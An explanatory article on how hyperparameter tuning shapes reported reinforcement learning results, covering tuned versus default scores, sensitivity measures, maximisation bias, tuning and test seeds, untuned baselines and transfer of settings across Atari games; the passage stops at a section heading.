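A method's score depends on how much its researchers tuned it, and the amount of tuning behind the main result varies from paper to paper. Someone who wants to predict a method's score on their own task has to work out how much tuning went into the score a paper reports, and whether they could do the same.

### Four scores from one sweep

Suppose a researcher tests three settings of a method in two environments and gets these normalised scores (invented figures):

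| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A (the default) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Setting B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Setting C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

A paper could summarise this sweep with any of four numbers:

| Score | Value here | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Default setting | 0.60 | Someone who runs the published code unchanged |
| Per-environment tuned score | (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85 | Someone who can repeat the search on their own task |
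| Cross-environment tuned score | 0.70 | Someone who needs one setting for many tasks |
| Average over randomly drawn settings | 0.63 | Someone with a new task and no idea which values suit it |

The default score is a fair guide only if the user's task resembles the ones the developers used to choose the default. In this example, they may have picked setting A because it did well in environment 1, which would be little evidence that it suits a task more like environment 2.

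The cross-environment tuned score suits the maintainer of a software library, who has to pick one default for all users. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) bases its benchmark on this score. The score is still a slightly optimistic estimate of performance in a third environment, because the researcher used results from the first two to find setting C.

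In *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) argue for averaging an algorithm's performance over random hyperparameter settings, because they want to know which algorithms do well in many environments with little or no tuning for each. They object that tuned scores leave out the data used for tuning. As an extreme case, they imagine an algorithm that treats every weight in its policy as a hyperparameter. With enough tuning, it would look perfect even though all the learning had happened during tuning.

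The random average depends on the ranges from which the researcher draws, which is its weakness. Adding a fourth setting that scores 0 in both environments would lower it from 0.63 to 0.48 and leave the other three numbers unchanged. Jordan, Cohen and Thomas warn in *Using Cumulative Distribution Based Performance Analysis to Benchmark Models* that an algorithm with poor ranges can look arbitrarily worse than one whose ranges hold only good values. They suggest taking ranges from published work on similar problems if the algorithm's developers give none.

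Most users do something between trying one random setting and searching exhaustively. Someone who tries two random settings on each task and keeps the better one would average 0.74 in this example, roughly halfway between 0.63 and 0.85. A tuned score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the number of settings tried.

### Measuring reliance on tuning

*A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, by Adkins, Bowling and White, defines a method's sensitivity as its per-environment tuned score minus its cross-environment tuned score:

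$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e}\max_{h}\, s(e,h) \;-\; \max_{h}\,\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e} s(e,h)$$

Here $s(e,h)$ is the normalised score of setting $h$ in environment $e$, and $E$ is the number of environments. The first term is the average score when each environment uses its own best setting. The second is the highest average score that any single setting achieves across all environments. In the example, the sensitivity is 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15.

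The measured sensitivity depends on which settings the researcher tries. Without setting C, the best shared setting would score 0.60 and the sensitivity would be 0.25. Adding settings can also increase sensitivity. For example, a new setting that scores 1.0 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2 would raise the average score with per-environment tuning to 0.90 but leave the best shared score at 0.70, for a sensitivity of 0.20. A comparison between two methods is only fair if their grids are equally wide and fine.

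Sensitivity also depends on the choice of environments. Adding a third environment in which every setting scores 0.9 lowers the sensitivity from 0.15 to 0.10. Adkins and colleagues point out that someone could add easy environments to make a method look less sensitive. Their normalisation partly counteracts this by setting the 5th percentile of all observed scores in each environment to 0 and the 95th to 1, which stretches small differences in an easy environment.

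This measure and a sensitivity curve can lead to different conclusions. A method that works at only one learning rate has a steep curve, but this measure gives it a sensitivity of zero if the same learning rate is best in every environment. A method that fails everywhere also has a sensitivity of zero, so the number means little without a performance score.

### The performance-sensitivity plane

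Adkins and colleagues plot the two together, with sensitivity on the horizontal axis and the per-environment tuned score on the vertical axis. They put a familiar method at the centre as a reference and draw a diagonal line through it, along which performance and sensitivity rise by equal amounts. A modified method can then fall into one of five regions:

| Region | Per-environment tuned score | Sensitivity | Best single setting |
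|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Higher | Lower | Better |
| 2 | Higher | Higher, but by less | Better |
| 3 | Lower | Lower, and by more | Better |
| 4 | Higher | Higher, and by more | Worse |
| 5 | Lower | Higher | Worse |

The last column follows from the formula, because subtracting the sensitivity from the per-environment tuned score gives the cross-environment tuned score. All points on the diagonal have the same cross-environment tuned score, so anyone who plans to use a single setting only needs to check whether a method lies above the line.

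Suppose the reference method has a tuned score of 0.85 and a sensitivity of 0.15, as in the example, and that two modifications raise the tuned score to 0.90, the first with a sensitivity of 0.17 and the second with a sensitivity of 0.25. A paper that reported only tuned scores would show the same improvement for both. But the score of the best single setting rises from 0.70 to 0.73 with the first modification and falls to 0.65 with the second.

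### Does normalisation make PPO easier to tune?

Many versions of PPO rescale some of the quantities the agent learns from. The usual argument is that rewards differ greatly in size between environments, so rescaling should let the same learning rate work in more of them. Adkins and colleagues tested this by adding six kinds of normalisation to plain PPO, one at a time.

The researchers varied four hyperparameters: the learning rates of the policy network and the value network, the weight on a bonus for trying varied actions, and λ, which sets how far the agent relies on actual rewards rather than its own predictions. Five values of each gave 625 settings. They trained every version 200 times at every setting on five simulated robots, more than 4.3 million runs in total, and excluded settings where more than 10% of runs diverged.

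Three of the six variants rescale the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. All three raised both tuned performance and sensitivity. The most common, which rescales advantages within each small batch of data, gained more performance than sensitivity and landed in region 2. The other two, which come from a later agent called DreamerV3, gained more sensitivity than performance and landed in region 4, so their best single setting did worse than plain PPO's.

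None of the other three variants raised performance and lowered sensitivity either. Compressing the value network's targets reduced performance and may have made PPO slightly more sensitive. Two ways of rescaling the agent's observations may have reduced sensitivity a little, but the confidence intervals were too wide to be sure.

This is good evidence that, on these robots, normalising advantages improves PPO partly by increasing how much tuning helps. The result held when the researchers dropped any one of the five robots, since the variants mostly stayed in the same regions. The robots are fairly similar, though, and Adkins and colleagues note that compressing the value targets might help more where rewards differ more in size. The grid is also coarse. Neighbouring learning rates differ by a factor of ten, which disadvantages any variant whose best learning rate falls between two of them.

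### How many hyperparameters need tuning

Two methods can have the same sensitivity but need very different amounts of tuning. One might need only a new learning rate in each environment, while the other needs new values for a dozen interacting hyperparameters. Adkins and colleagues distinguish these cases with a second measure, effective hyperparameter dimensionality. It is the smallest number of hyperparameters that need tuning per environment to reach 95% of the per-environment tuned score, with the rest fixed at their values in the best shared setting.

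Suppose two methods each have four hyperparameters, and these are the scores from tuning the most useful one, two, three or four of them (invented figures):

| Hyperparameters tuned per environment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Method Y | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Methods X and Y both have a sensitivity of 0.15. The threshold is 95% of 0.85, or about 0.81, so the dimensionality is 2 for X and 4 for Y. With five values per hyperparameter, a full grid for each new environment would take 25 settings for X and 625 for Y.

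In the PPO study, the two DreamerV3 variants of advantage scaling were in the same region of the plane. But the variant that avoids magnifying very small advantages did better when the researchers tuned only a few hyperparameters. Whether plain PPO or the other variant ranked higher depended on how many hyperparameters they tuned.

A low dimensionality is of limited help to a user with a new task, who doesn't know which two hyperparameters to tune, because the researchers identify the most useful subset only after running the full sweep. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) found that one or two hyperparameters usually mattered most in each environment, but which ones mattered varied between environments. For PPO, the most important was the learning rate on Acrobot, the swinging-pendulum task, and the clipping range on Pendulum,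 a similar task with a single joint. They recommend tuning as many hyperparameters as possible.

### The best of many noisy scores

Tuned scores tend to be too high even when the tuning is honest, because a researcher who tries many settings and reports the best average is likely to pick one that was lucky as well as good. Statisticians call this maximisation bias.

Suppose that ten settings are equally good, that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 20, and that the researcher trains each setting five times. The average of five runs has a standard deviation of 20/√5, or about 8.9. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning setting looks about 14 points better than it is. The bias grows with the number of settings and shrinks with the number of runs:

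| Equally good settings tried | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average bias with 5 runs each | 5 | 14 | 22 | 29 |
| Average bias with 30 runs each | 2 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

Patterson and colleagues point out that researchers can report ever higher performance in this way without changing the algorithm. The table shows a bad case because its settings all have the same average. If one setting is far better than the rest, it will score best without help from luck, and the bias nearly disappears. But in a well-chosen range, many settings may be almost equally good.

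The bias also creates false differences between methods. If two methods are equally good, but a team tries 100 settings of its own method and ten of the rival's, with five runs per setting, its own method will appear about 9 points better on average.

Noise also inflates the sensitivity measure. If ten settings are equally good in each of five environments, with the same spread and five runs each, the per-environment tuned score will be about 14 points too high. The cross-environment tuned score will be only about 6 points too high, because averaging over five environments cancels some of the noise before the researcher picks the best setting. The measured sensitivity is therefore about 8 points when the true value is zero. This is a minor concern in the PPO study, which used 200 runs per setting, but it would be serious in a typical sweep with three to five runs.

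### Running the winner again

The standard way to remove the luck that helped a setting win a sweep is to train it again with new seeds and report only the new runs. Patterson and colleagues call this a reasonable place to start and much better than reporting the results of the sweep.

The new score is a fair estimate for the chosen setting, which may not be the best one. Suppose nine settings have a true average of 100 and one has 110, again with a standard deviation of 20 and five runs each. The researcher will pick the best setting only about 38% of the time. The rest of the time they will pick a setting with a true average of 100, train it 100 more times, and report an interval of about 96 to 104. A reader who takes that interval as the best the method can do will underestimate the method and be too confident in that estimate.

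Whether this matters depends on the claim. Someone who will use the published setting needs to know how well it works. Someone comparing the potential of two methods also needs to know how much tuned results would vary across repeated searches. Jordan and colleagues object to tuned scores partly because the usual intervals leave out this variation.

Repeating the whole search many times would show how unstable the tuned score is, but it would take an enormous amount of compute. Patterson and colleagues propose a bootstrap method that needs less. The researcher resamples each setting's existing runs with replacement, averages them, and records the highest average across settings. After many repetitions, the spread of the recorded values shows the instability. However, their mean is still too high, because resampling adds noise before the maximum is taken. With ten equally good settings and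 ten runs each, the best average in the original sweep would be about 10 points too high, and the mean of the bootstrap values about 13. Researchers could fix this by scoring each winning setting only on the runs that its resample left out.

With a fixed budget, running each setting more times means trying fewer settings. Hertel, Baldi and Gillen (2020), in *Quantity vs. Quality*, studied this trade-off by tuning PPO with a budget of 100 runs and then testing each winner with 20 new seeds. On Cartpole, random search found settings that averaged 139 when it tried 100 settings once each, 123 with about 33 tried three times each, and 106 with 20 tried five times each. The pattern was less clear on a pendulum task, where one run per setting gave −449, three gave −490 and five gave −445.

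The Cartpole result is probably due partly to the wide search ranges. They included discount factors down to 0, at which an agent ignores future rewards, so finding any good setting mattered more than telling good ones apart. Bayesian optimisation, which fits a model to the scores so far to choose the next setting, did best on both tasks when it allowed for noise. The results of all these comparisons are trustworthy because of the 20 new runs.

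### Tuning seeds and test seeds

Eimer and colleagues measured how much worse a tuned score can get on new seeds. They tuned PPO on Acrobot with several automatic methods, judging each setting by its average score over one, three, five or ten tuning seeds. They then trained the chosen setting on ten test seeds not used in the search. The table gives results for random search and for DEHB, an evolutionary method that gives most settings only short trial runs. The scores are returns with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

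| Number of tuning seeds | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB, tuning seeds | 71 | 76 | 79 | 156 |
| DEHB, test seeds | 341 | 381 | 465 | 465 |
| Random search, tuning seeds | 78 | 88 | 89 | 108 |
| Random search, test seeds | 137 | 99 | 117 | 100 |

DEHB scores slightly better than random search on the tuning seeds, whether one, three or five are used. On test seeds it scores far worse than random search in all three cases, and with one tuning seed its test score is nearly five times as bad as its tuning score. A paper that reported scores on tuning seeds would have recommended the wrong tuning method.

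A gap this large reflects more than slight luck among similar settings. Eimer and colleagues found that some of the best individual runs came from unstable settings that did poorly with most seeds. A search that evaluates each setting on one seed can easily choose such a setting, and the seed then acts like another hyperparameter that nobody else can use.

Using more tuning seeds didn't reliably solve the problem. Eimer and colleagues report that test performance generally got worse beyond three tuning seeds, perhaps because averaging over more seeds makes the search harder. But random search with ten tuning seeds did about as well as with three on Acrobot, and slightly better on Pendulum. Each result averages only five repetitions of the search, and some vary widely, so the best number of tuning seeds remains uncertain.

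DEHB did much better on six harder tasks, three in robot simulations and three in video games. It was the most consistent of the automatic methods, and it matched or beat published hand-tuned settings overall. On the games it used at most 64 full runs, compared with 810 for the hand-tuned method. The Acrobot result therefore matters for how to report a tuned score, but it isn't a reason to avoid automatic tuning.

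Eimer and colleagues recommend that researchers list the seeds they used for tuning and for testing, and describe how they chose the settings. They also warn against reporting a new method on its tuning seeds and the baselines on unseen seeds, because only the new method then benefits from settings that happened to work well on the seeds used to choose them.

### Untuned baselines

A new method can also look good because its rivals were not tuned. Patterson and colleagues imagine a researcher who tunes a simple new agent, DeepQ, for a simulated landing task called Lunar Lander. The researcher compares it with a freely available version of DQN whose default settings suit another environment, and DeepQ appears much better. But when Patterson and colleagues retuned DQN for Lunar Lander, its performance improved greatly, so most of DeepQ's apparent advantage came from DQN's old settings rather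 than DeepQ's design.

Defaults in popular software libraries can be just as misleading. *SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, started with a widely used library's default PPO settings and separately changed the learning rate, the discount factor and the clipping range. It trained 20 agents for each version, and final performance differed drastically between versions. The agents with the new learning rate and those with the new discount factor were still improving when training ended, so longer training might have changed the ranking of the four versions.

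Some papers check their baselines' default settings, though not always thoroughly. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) swept one hyperparameter for each of two baselines on a task of swinging up and balancing a pole. It varied PPO's clipping range from 0.01 to 100 and MPO's temperature from 0.001 to 1,000. No value clearly beat the defaults, so the researchers used them throughout.

The ranges are wide, but the check covers one task and leaves out the learning rate, which might matter more. A second comparison in the same paper is more convincing. The researchers tested their method against separate implementations of MPO and SAC tuned extensively for each task, and it still had the lowest average shortfall from the best known performance. They report no such tuned version of PPO, so that comparison remains unsettled.

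Patterson and colleagues say that every method should get at least the same number of hyperparameter settings. If one method has a single hyperparameter and another has two, and six values are tested for the first method, then six combinations should be tested for the second. This equalises the maximisation bias, but it isn't perfectly fair, since six combinations cover two dimensions more thinly than six values cover one. They know of no exact rule for fairness, but suggest that researchers either test on environments where the baseline's developers already tuned it or handicap their own method, for example with a smaller network. If the handicapped method still wins, its real advantage is probably larger than the measured one.

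### What 160,000 policies show about tuning

The largest recent study of tuning covers offline learning, in which an agent trains only on a fixed set of recorded experience. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, trying 200 hyperparameter settings for most combinations of algorithm and dataset.

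Tuning changed how the algorithms ranked in a comparison, on 49 datasets, of tuned agents with agents trained using the original code and published settings. The algorithm BCQ beat another algorithm, IQL, with the published settings but lost to it after tuning. Behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions, often ranked near the bottom in earlier comparisons. After tuning, it ranked in the middle on robot control and similar tasks, and a version that copies only the better recordings ranked first on Atari games.

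On the continuous-control tasks, which include the robots, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 settings. The ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle, which makes sense if several finish close together. If two algorithms eventually reach 0.93 and 0.91, a search can bring both within 0.05 of their final scores and still have them in the wrong order. On these tasks, someone who needs one good agent can therefore stop sooner than someone who wants to publish a ranking. On Atari, however, the ranking was fairly stable after 10 to 25 settings, while the best scores kept improving.

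Omi and colleagues also found that scores varied more across settings than across seeds in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, and in 83% after they removed outlying settings. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. They conclude that extra seeds can't make up for a poor search over settings, because settings are the larger source of uncertainty.

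That conclusion is sound for someone who hasn't yet found a good setting, but the 92% needs to be interpreted carefully. The researchers measured variation across seeds with five runs at one strong setting for each combination. Eimer and colleagues found that seeds matter most at middling settings, so measuring at a strong one probably understates their effect. Offline learning also removes one of the main reasons seeds matter, because an unlucky early action can't change the data. The balance between the effects of settings and seeds could be different in ordinary reinforcement learning.

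The result for the best quarter is more relevant to published comparisons, which usually involve well-tuned methods. Each of the 200 settings has only one trained policy, so the spread across settings includes variation from the random seed. Much of the difference between two good settings may therefore be noise. Once a search has reached the best quarter, repeating a few strong settings with new seeds is more useful than searching for a better one.

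The study also puts real numbers on the gap between default and tuned performance. For six algorithms, Omi and colleagues compared three kinds of setting on 25 environments:

| Setting | IQM |
|---|---|
| Library default | 0.47 |
| New default derived from other environments | 0.70 |
| Tuned for each environment | 0.93 |

The new default for each numerical hyperparameter was its median value among the best 10% of settings in each of the other environments. The defaults used on each of the 25 test environments were chosen without data from that environment, so this is a stricter test than the cross-environment tuned score. The new defaults achieved half of the benefit of tuning without any trials on the new task. A low default score may therefore mean only that the default was not chosen carefully.

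### When tuned performance is the right number

Tuned performance is worth reporting for three reasons. A new idea often comes with hyperparameters that nobody yet understands, and Patterson and colleagues accept near-optimal tuning in that case if there is reason to think that someone could later automate the choice. A method that does badly even at its best setting probably has a fundamental weakness that no default will fix. Comparing two untuned methods may mostly measure which default happened to suit the task.

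The tuned score is also realistic for users who only need to solve a simulated problem, such as a game, because they can run the simulator as often as their computing resources allow and keep the best agent. Patterson and colleagues ask only that researchers count this search, and the computation it uses, as part of the algorithm. A method that reaches 0.90 after 500 trials may be a worse choice than one that reaches 0.88 after 20.

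This defence fails where the user can't try many settings. Jordan and colleagues list slow simulations, agents with long lifetimes, tasks with no simulator, and cases where a bad policy is dangerous or expensive. Patterson and colleagues give the example of data-centre cooling, where testing even a handful of settings may be unrealistic. If each trial took a month, the 25 trials at the low end of the JumpStart range would take just over two years, and some of them might overheat the servers.

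There is also no standard way to tune without such trials. In ordinary machine learning, people hold back part of their data and choose the setting that does best on it. Patterson and colleagues say that reinforcement learning has no general equivalent. One option is to tune on related simulated tasks and keep the best setting, though nobody knows much about how to choose those tasks. Another is to learn a simulator from recorded data and tune inside it, but the result then depends on how accurate the simulator is. A third is to use defaults like those from JumpStart. The 0.23 gap between these defaults and full tuning is a reasonable first estimate of the performance a user loses, at least in offline learning.

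For these users, a paper should report the score of a setting that the researchers fixed before they saw the test environment, along with the share of runs that failed. Researchers who have swept several environments can estimate this score without more training. They leave out one environment, choose the setting that does best across the others, and look up its score on the environment they left out. They then repeat this for each environment. In the three-setting example, they would choose setting B for environment 1 and setting A for environment 2, and the average score would be 0.35, compared with 0.85 with tuning.

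## What results from one environment support

Ablations and sweeps take many runs, so researchers often do them in just one environment. Whether one is enough depends on the claim. Results from one environment can show that an outcome is possible, that a general claim is false, or that a proposed explanation holds where nothing else interferes. They give little reason to expect the same result in another environment, because how much a component helps and which hyperparameter values work best both vary between tasks.

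### Demonstrations, counterexamples and diagnostic environments

One environment is enough to show that something is possible. Patterson and colleagues give the first DQN experiments on Atari games as an example, and say that good performance on a problem nobody yet knows how to solve can be worth reporting without comparing it to other algorithms.

A single environment can also refute a general claim. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a PPO agent learned to park in a perpendicular space after some tuning. The same settings worked for diagonal parking but failed for parallel parking, even with a reward adapted to it. Parallel parking needed different learning rates, more stored experience, larger batches and longer training. This failure disproves the claim that settings tuned for one kind of parking suit the others, which the success with diagonal parking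 could not have established.

Patterson and colleagues recommend testing an explanation first in a diagnostic environment, a small problem that isolates the issue a method is meant to solve. The classic example is Baird's counterexample, a seven-state problem that makes TD learning diverge. TD learning predicts the future reward from each state and corrects each prediction partly using its prediction for the next state. Every reward is zero, so the right prediction is zero everywhere. But the states share weights, so correcting one prediction changes others. The agent is also learning about a policy that would stay in the seventh state, using experience spread over all seven. The corrections that would stop the shared weights from growing therefore happen too rarely, and the predictions grow without limit.

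This example is enough to show that TD can diverge under these conditions. Researchers have also used it to test remedies. Holding the prediction targets fixed for several updates at a time seems to cure the divergence, although no theory predicts this. Emphatic TD, a variant of TD, should converge in theory, but in practice it converges so poorly that it needs careful tuning. Neither result shows how often TD diverges on ordinary tasks, or whether these remedies would help there.

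A familiar benchmark can also expose a weakness. On Mountain Car, a simple agent finds a good policy in about a dozen episodes, while DQN learns much more slowly and settles on a worse one. This is a good reason to look for a flaw in DQN, even though few people need to solve a problem like Mountain Car.

### Components that matter in one environment but not another

An ablation can only measure a component's effect on the task tested. Removing an agent's memory does not hurt its performance if each screen already shows everything the agent needs. An exploration bonus may be essential on RiverSwim, an environment designed to test exploration, but useless in a game that gives rewards constantly.

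Patterson and colleagues report that Atari research on exploration had concentrated on a group of games known to be hard to explore. Researchers therefore missed that occasionally taking a random action, a much simpler approach, did better across the whole suite than methods that count how often the agent has visited each situation. The hard games were reasonable for testing a claim about hard exploration, but not a claim about Atari games in general.

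A component swap on 28 simulated control tasks gives a clearer picture of how far one environment can mislead. Patterson and colleagues trained DDPG, a method for controlling simulated robots, with two kinds of random noise added to its actions for exploration. One kind drifts smoothly from step to step, and the other is independent at every step. Over all 28 tasks there was no meaningful difference. The smooth noise did better on only ten tasks, and by a large margin only on one, in which a two-legged robot has to run. A paper that tested only that task would have reported a clear benefit. (Both versions used one setting for every task, so they note that separate tuning might have changed the result on the running task.)

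Results from one environment may not carry over even to another with the same name. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, comes in several versions, and *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) shows that the choice of version can drastically change how good an algorithm looks. They conclude that the different Hoppers don't even seem representative of each other, let alone of legged robots.

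### Flat curves in different places

Sweeps have a similar problem that is easier to miss. A method can have a flat sensitivity curve in every environment and still have no value that works in all of them. Here are invented scores for one method in two environments:

| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
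| Environment B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Each curve stays within 0.02 of its best over a tenfold range, so a sweep over that range in either environment would suggest that the learning rate hardly matters. But the two ranges don't overlap, and the best single learning rate for both environments, 0.003, averages 0.565 and scores only 0.35 in environment A. Tuning each environment separately would raise the average to 0.805, so the sensitivity, as the previous section defined it, is 0.24.

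Patterson and colleagues distinguish within-environment sensitivity, which is how much performance changes with a hyperparameter in one environment, from across-environment sensitivity, which is how hard it is to find one value that suits several. They swept eight learning rates for DQN, from about 0.0002 to 0.03. On Acrobot, Cartpole and Mountain Car alone, which researchers often use together, DQN looked insensitive in both senses. When they added Puddle World, DQN was still insensitive within each environment, but Cartpole and Puddle World had very few good learning rates in common. When they also added Lunar Lander, DQN was sensitive within an environment as well.

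The learning rates that avoid failures also differ between environments. On Cartpole, 1/128 was the safest of the four learning rates compared, although 1/512 had the best average. On Puddle World, runs split into a good group and a bad group at every learning rate, with more runs in the good group at smaller learning rates. A user who raised the learning rate because doing so reduced failures on Cartpole would therefore tend to get more failures on Puddle World.

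Sometimes a change to the method reduces the conflict. *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) reports a sweep of step size and exploration noise on five simulated robots. Many settings gave competitive results, but it was hard to find one constant noise level that suited every robot. The paper recommends lowering the noise during training, so that each agent passes through a range of levels. This seems better than asking users to find the right constant, as long as the schedule doesn't need retuning for each robot.

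### The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark

Patterson and colleagues address this concern with a benchmark procedure built around the cross-environment tuned score. They demonstrated it by comparing four algorithms on the five environments above and Cliff World, a small grid with a cliff to avoid. DQN and DeepQ use neural networks and differ only in their loss function. QLearning and ESARSA use tile coding, a simpler technique that covers the possible states with overlapping grids and learns a weight for each cell.

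The researcher first does a preliminary sweep, running every setting in every environment a few times. The demonstration used three runs of each setting per environment, with 48 settings for each neural-network agent and 72 for each tile-coding agent.

Next, the researcher normalises the scores. All the runs in an environment go into one pool, whatever their algorithm or setting, and a run's normalised score is the share of the pool that did worse:

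$$\text{normalised score of } x = \frac{\text{number of pooled runs scoring below } x}{\text{number of pooled runs}}$$

Suppose the pool contains returns of 20, 20, 25, 30, 120, 200, 240 and 250. The run with 120 beats four of the eight, so it scores 0.5, and the run with 250 scores 0.875. This puts environments with different reward scales on a common scale, but it discards the size of the differences between returns. Moving from 30 to 120 adds 0.125, and so does moving from 240 to 250. The scores also depend on which runs are in the pool, so including a weak algorithm raises the others' scores.

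In the third step, the researcher averages the normalised scores over the environments and selects the setting with the highest average. In the last step, the researcher runs that setting many more times, such as 100, in each environment and reports those results. So many runs are feasible because only one setting per algorithm is left.

DeepQ looked reliable when it was tuned separately for each environment. With one shared setting, it did worse than random actions on Cliff World and Lunar Lander, because the setting with the best average did well on other environments but poorly on those two. The ranking of the four algorithms was the same under both kinds of tuning, so anyone who looked only at the ranking would have missed the failure.

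Patterson and colleagues also calculated how much each algorithm lost when one shared setting replaced separate tuning. The loss varied widely between simulated repetitions of the experiment and reached almost 0.4 on the scale from 0 to 1. Some of the loss probably came from choosing the shared setting less accurately, rather than from conflicts between environments. They picked the shared setting using only three runs per environment, but the separately tuned settings using 250 runs each. The tile-coding agents lost more than the neural-network agents, which they attributed to the larger number of settings tried.

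Because an average can hide a failure in one environment, they also tried selecting the setting with the best score in its worst environment. The results were similar and slightly steadier, but both neural-network agents still varied a lot on Lunar Lander. DQN did worst on Cartpole at many settings, so Cartpole largely determined which setting was selected. This criterion suits a user who can't accept failure in any environment, but it doesn't count improvements in environments other than the worst one.

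### Tuning on two environments and testing on six

Tuning on a few environments and using the chosen setting on the rest takes less compute. An early and influential proposal for Atari was to tune on five of the 57 games. Patterson and colleagues tested this idea by simulating 10,000 experiments, each of which tuned on two environments chosen at random from a set of six and evaluated the chosen setting on all six.

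The ranking of the algorithms varied greatly between experiments, even with 100 runs of every setting in both tuning environments. With three runs, only about 40% of the experiments put the four algorithms in the right order. The 95% interval for DQN's score on Lunar Lander ran from 0.05 to 0.98, nearly the whole scale. Tuning on all six environments with three runs each gave the right order in all 10,000 experiments, so 18 runs of each setting across six environments ranked the algorithms more reliably than 200 runs across two.

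That comparison is a little unfair, because the full benchmark tests a setting in the same six environments used to tune it, while the smaller version tests it in four that were not used for tuning. But a user who applies a published setting to their own task is also using it in a new environment, so the unstable results are a more realistic guide for them.

*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends using separate environments for tuning and evaluation where possible, and comparing algorithms only on the evaluation set. This is the right design for a claim about new tasks, but the tuning set has to be large and varied enough. In the six-environment study, tuning on four environments distinguished DQN from DeepQ but not the two best algorithms from each other.

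### How hyperparameter rankings change between games

Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) studied the problem on a larger scale in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*. They varied 12 hyperparameters of two agents on 26 Atari games, with five seeds each. The agents were DER, a version of Rainbow, and DrQ(ε), a variant of DQN. Both came from work that limited training to 100,000 actions per game, or about two hours of play. They also trained the agents for 100 times as long, and the study took about 108,000 runs in total.

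They measured consistency with a score based on rankings. Suppose three batch sizes rank as follows in three games (invented figures):

| Batch size | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Highest minus lowest rank | Divided by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

For each value, the researcher takes the difference between its highest and lowest rank across the games and divides it by the largest possible difference, which is the number of values minus one. The score is the average over the values, here (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. With only the first two games, the score would be 0. A high score suggests that the hyperparameter needs retuning in a new game.

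Values whose confidence intervals overlap share ranks, so small random differences do not count as changes in order. However, this means a low score can come from either a consistent order or too few seeds to detect a difference. If five seeds are too few to tell the three batch sizes apart in any game, all three get rank 2 in every game and the score is 0, even if the true order changes from game to game.

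The rankings mostly carried over from one agent to the other, with every score below 0.5, but mostly not from the short budget to the long one. For instance, updating the network after every action was best on the short budget, while less frequent updates were clearly better on the long one.

The scores were highest for comparisons between games. With the long budget, a batch size of 4 was DrQ(ε)'s best value on Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Seaquest, but its worst on nearly all the other games. For DER, a discount factor of 0.99 was best on 12 games but worst on Private Eye. A researcher who tuned DER on Gopher alone would have chosen 0.9, which gave about 4.5 times the return of 0.99 there.

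Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that hyperparameters transfer less well between games than between agents or budgets. The scores alone are weak evidence for this, because each score depends on the most extreme ranks, and an extreme rank is much more likely to occur among 26 games than among two agents or two budgets. If three values were ranked at random, the expected score would be 0.44 for two rankings and almost 1 for 26. The reversals in individual games are better evidence that tuning on one game is unsafe.

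They also write that no single setting will ever give strong performance in all environments, but a study of two related agents can't establish that. A shared setting can also be useful without being strong everywhere, like the JumpStart defaults, which achieved half the benefit of tuning.

### How Rainbow caught up with the method that had beaten it

DER exists because of a dispute about tuning. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimPLe, which learns to predict the next frames of a game and then trains its policy on those predictions. With 100,000 actions per game, SimPLe beat Rainbow on most of the 26 games. The researchers had tuned Rainbow for the comparison, but only on Pong and for a budget of one million actions.

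van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, then retuned Rainbow for the short budget. The algorithm was the same, but it now updated its network after every action instead of every fourth, and learned from ten consecutive rewards at a time instead of three. This version, later known as DER, outscored SimPLe's first published results with less experience and less computation.

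By then Kaiser and colleagues had improved SimPLe, and they report that the improved version and DER each won 13 of the 26 games. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) found the same even split with another retuned version of Rainbow. SimPLe also took far longer to train, needing over three weeks for 100,000 actions. So the original comparison was accurate for one setting of Rainbow, but it didn't show that learning a model of the game used limited experience better than Rainbow could.

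The new values weren't universal either. Learning from about ten rewards at a time was best on the short budget, but on the long one Obando-Ceron and colleagues got DER's best results with as few as one. For tuning, the training budget is part of the environment, because a setting that suits two hours of play may be a bad choice for 200 hours of the same game.

### How often a different benchmark names a different winner

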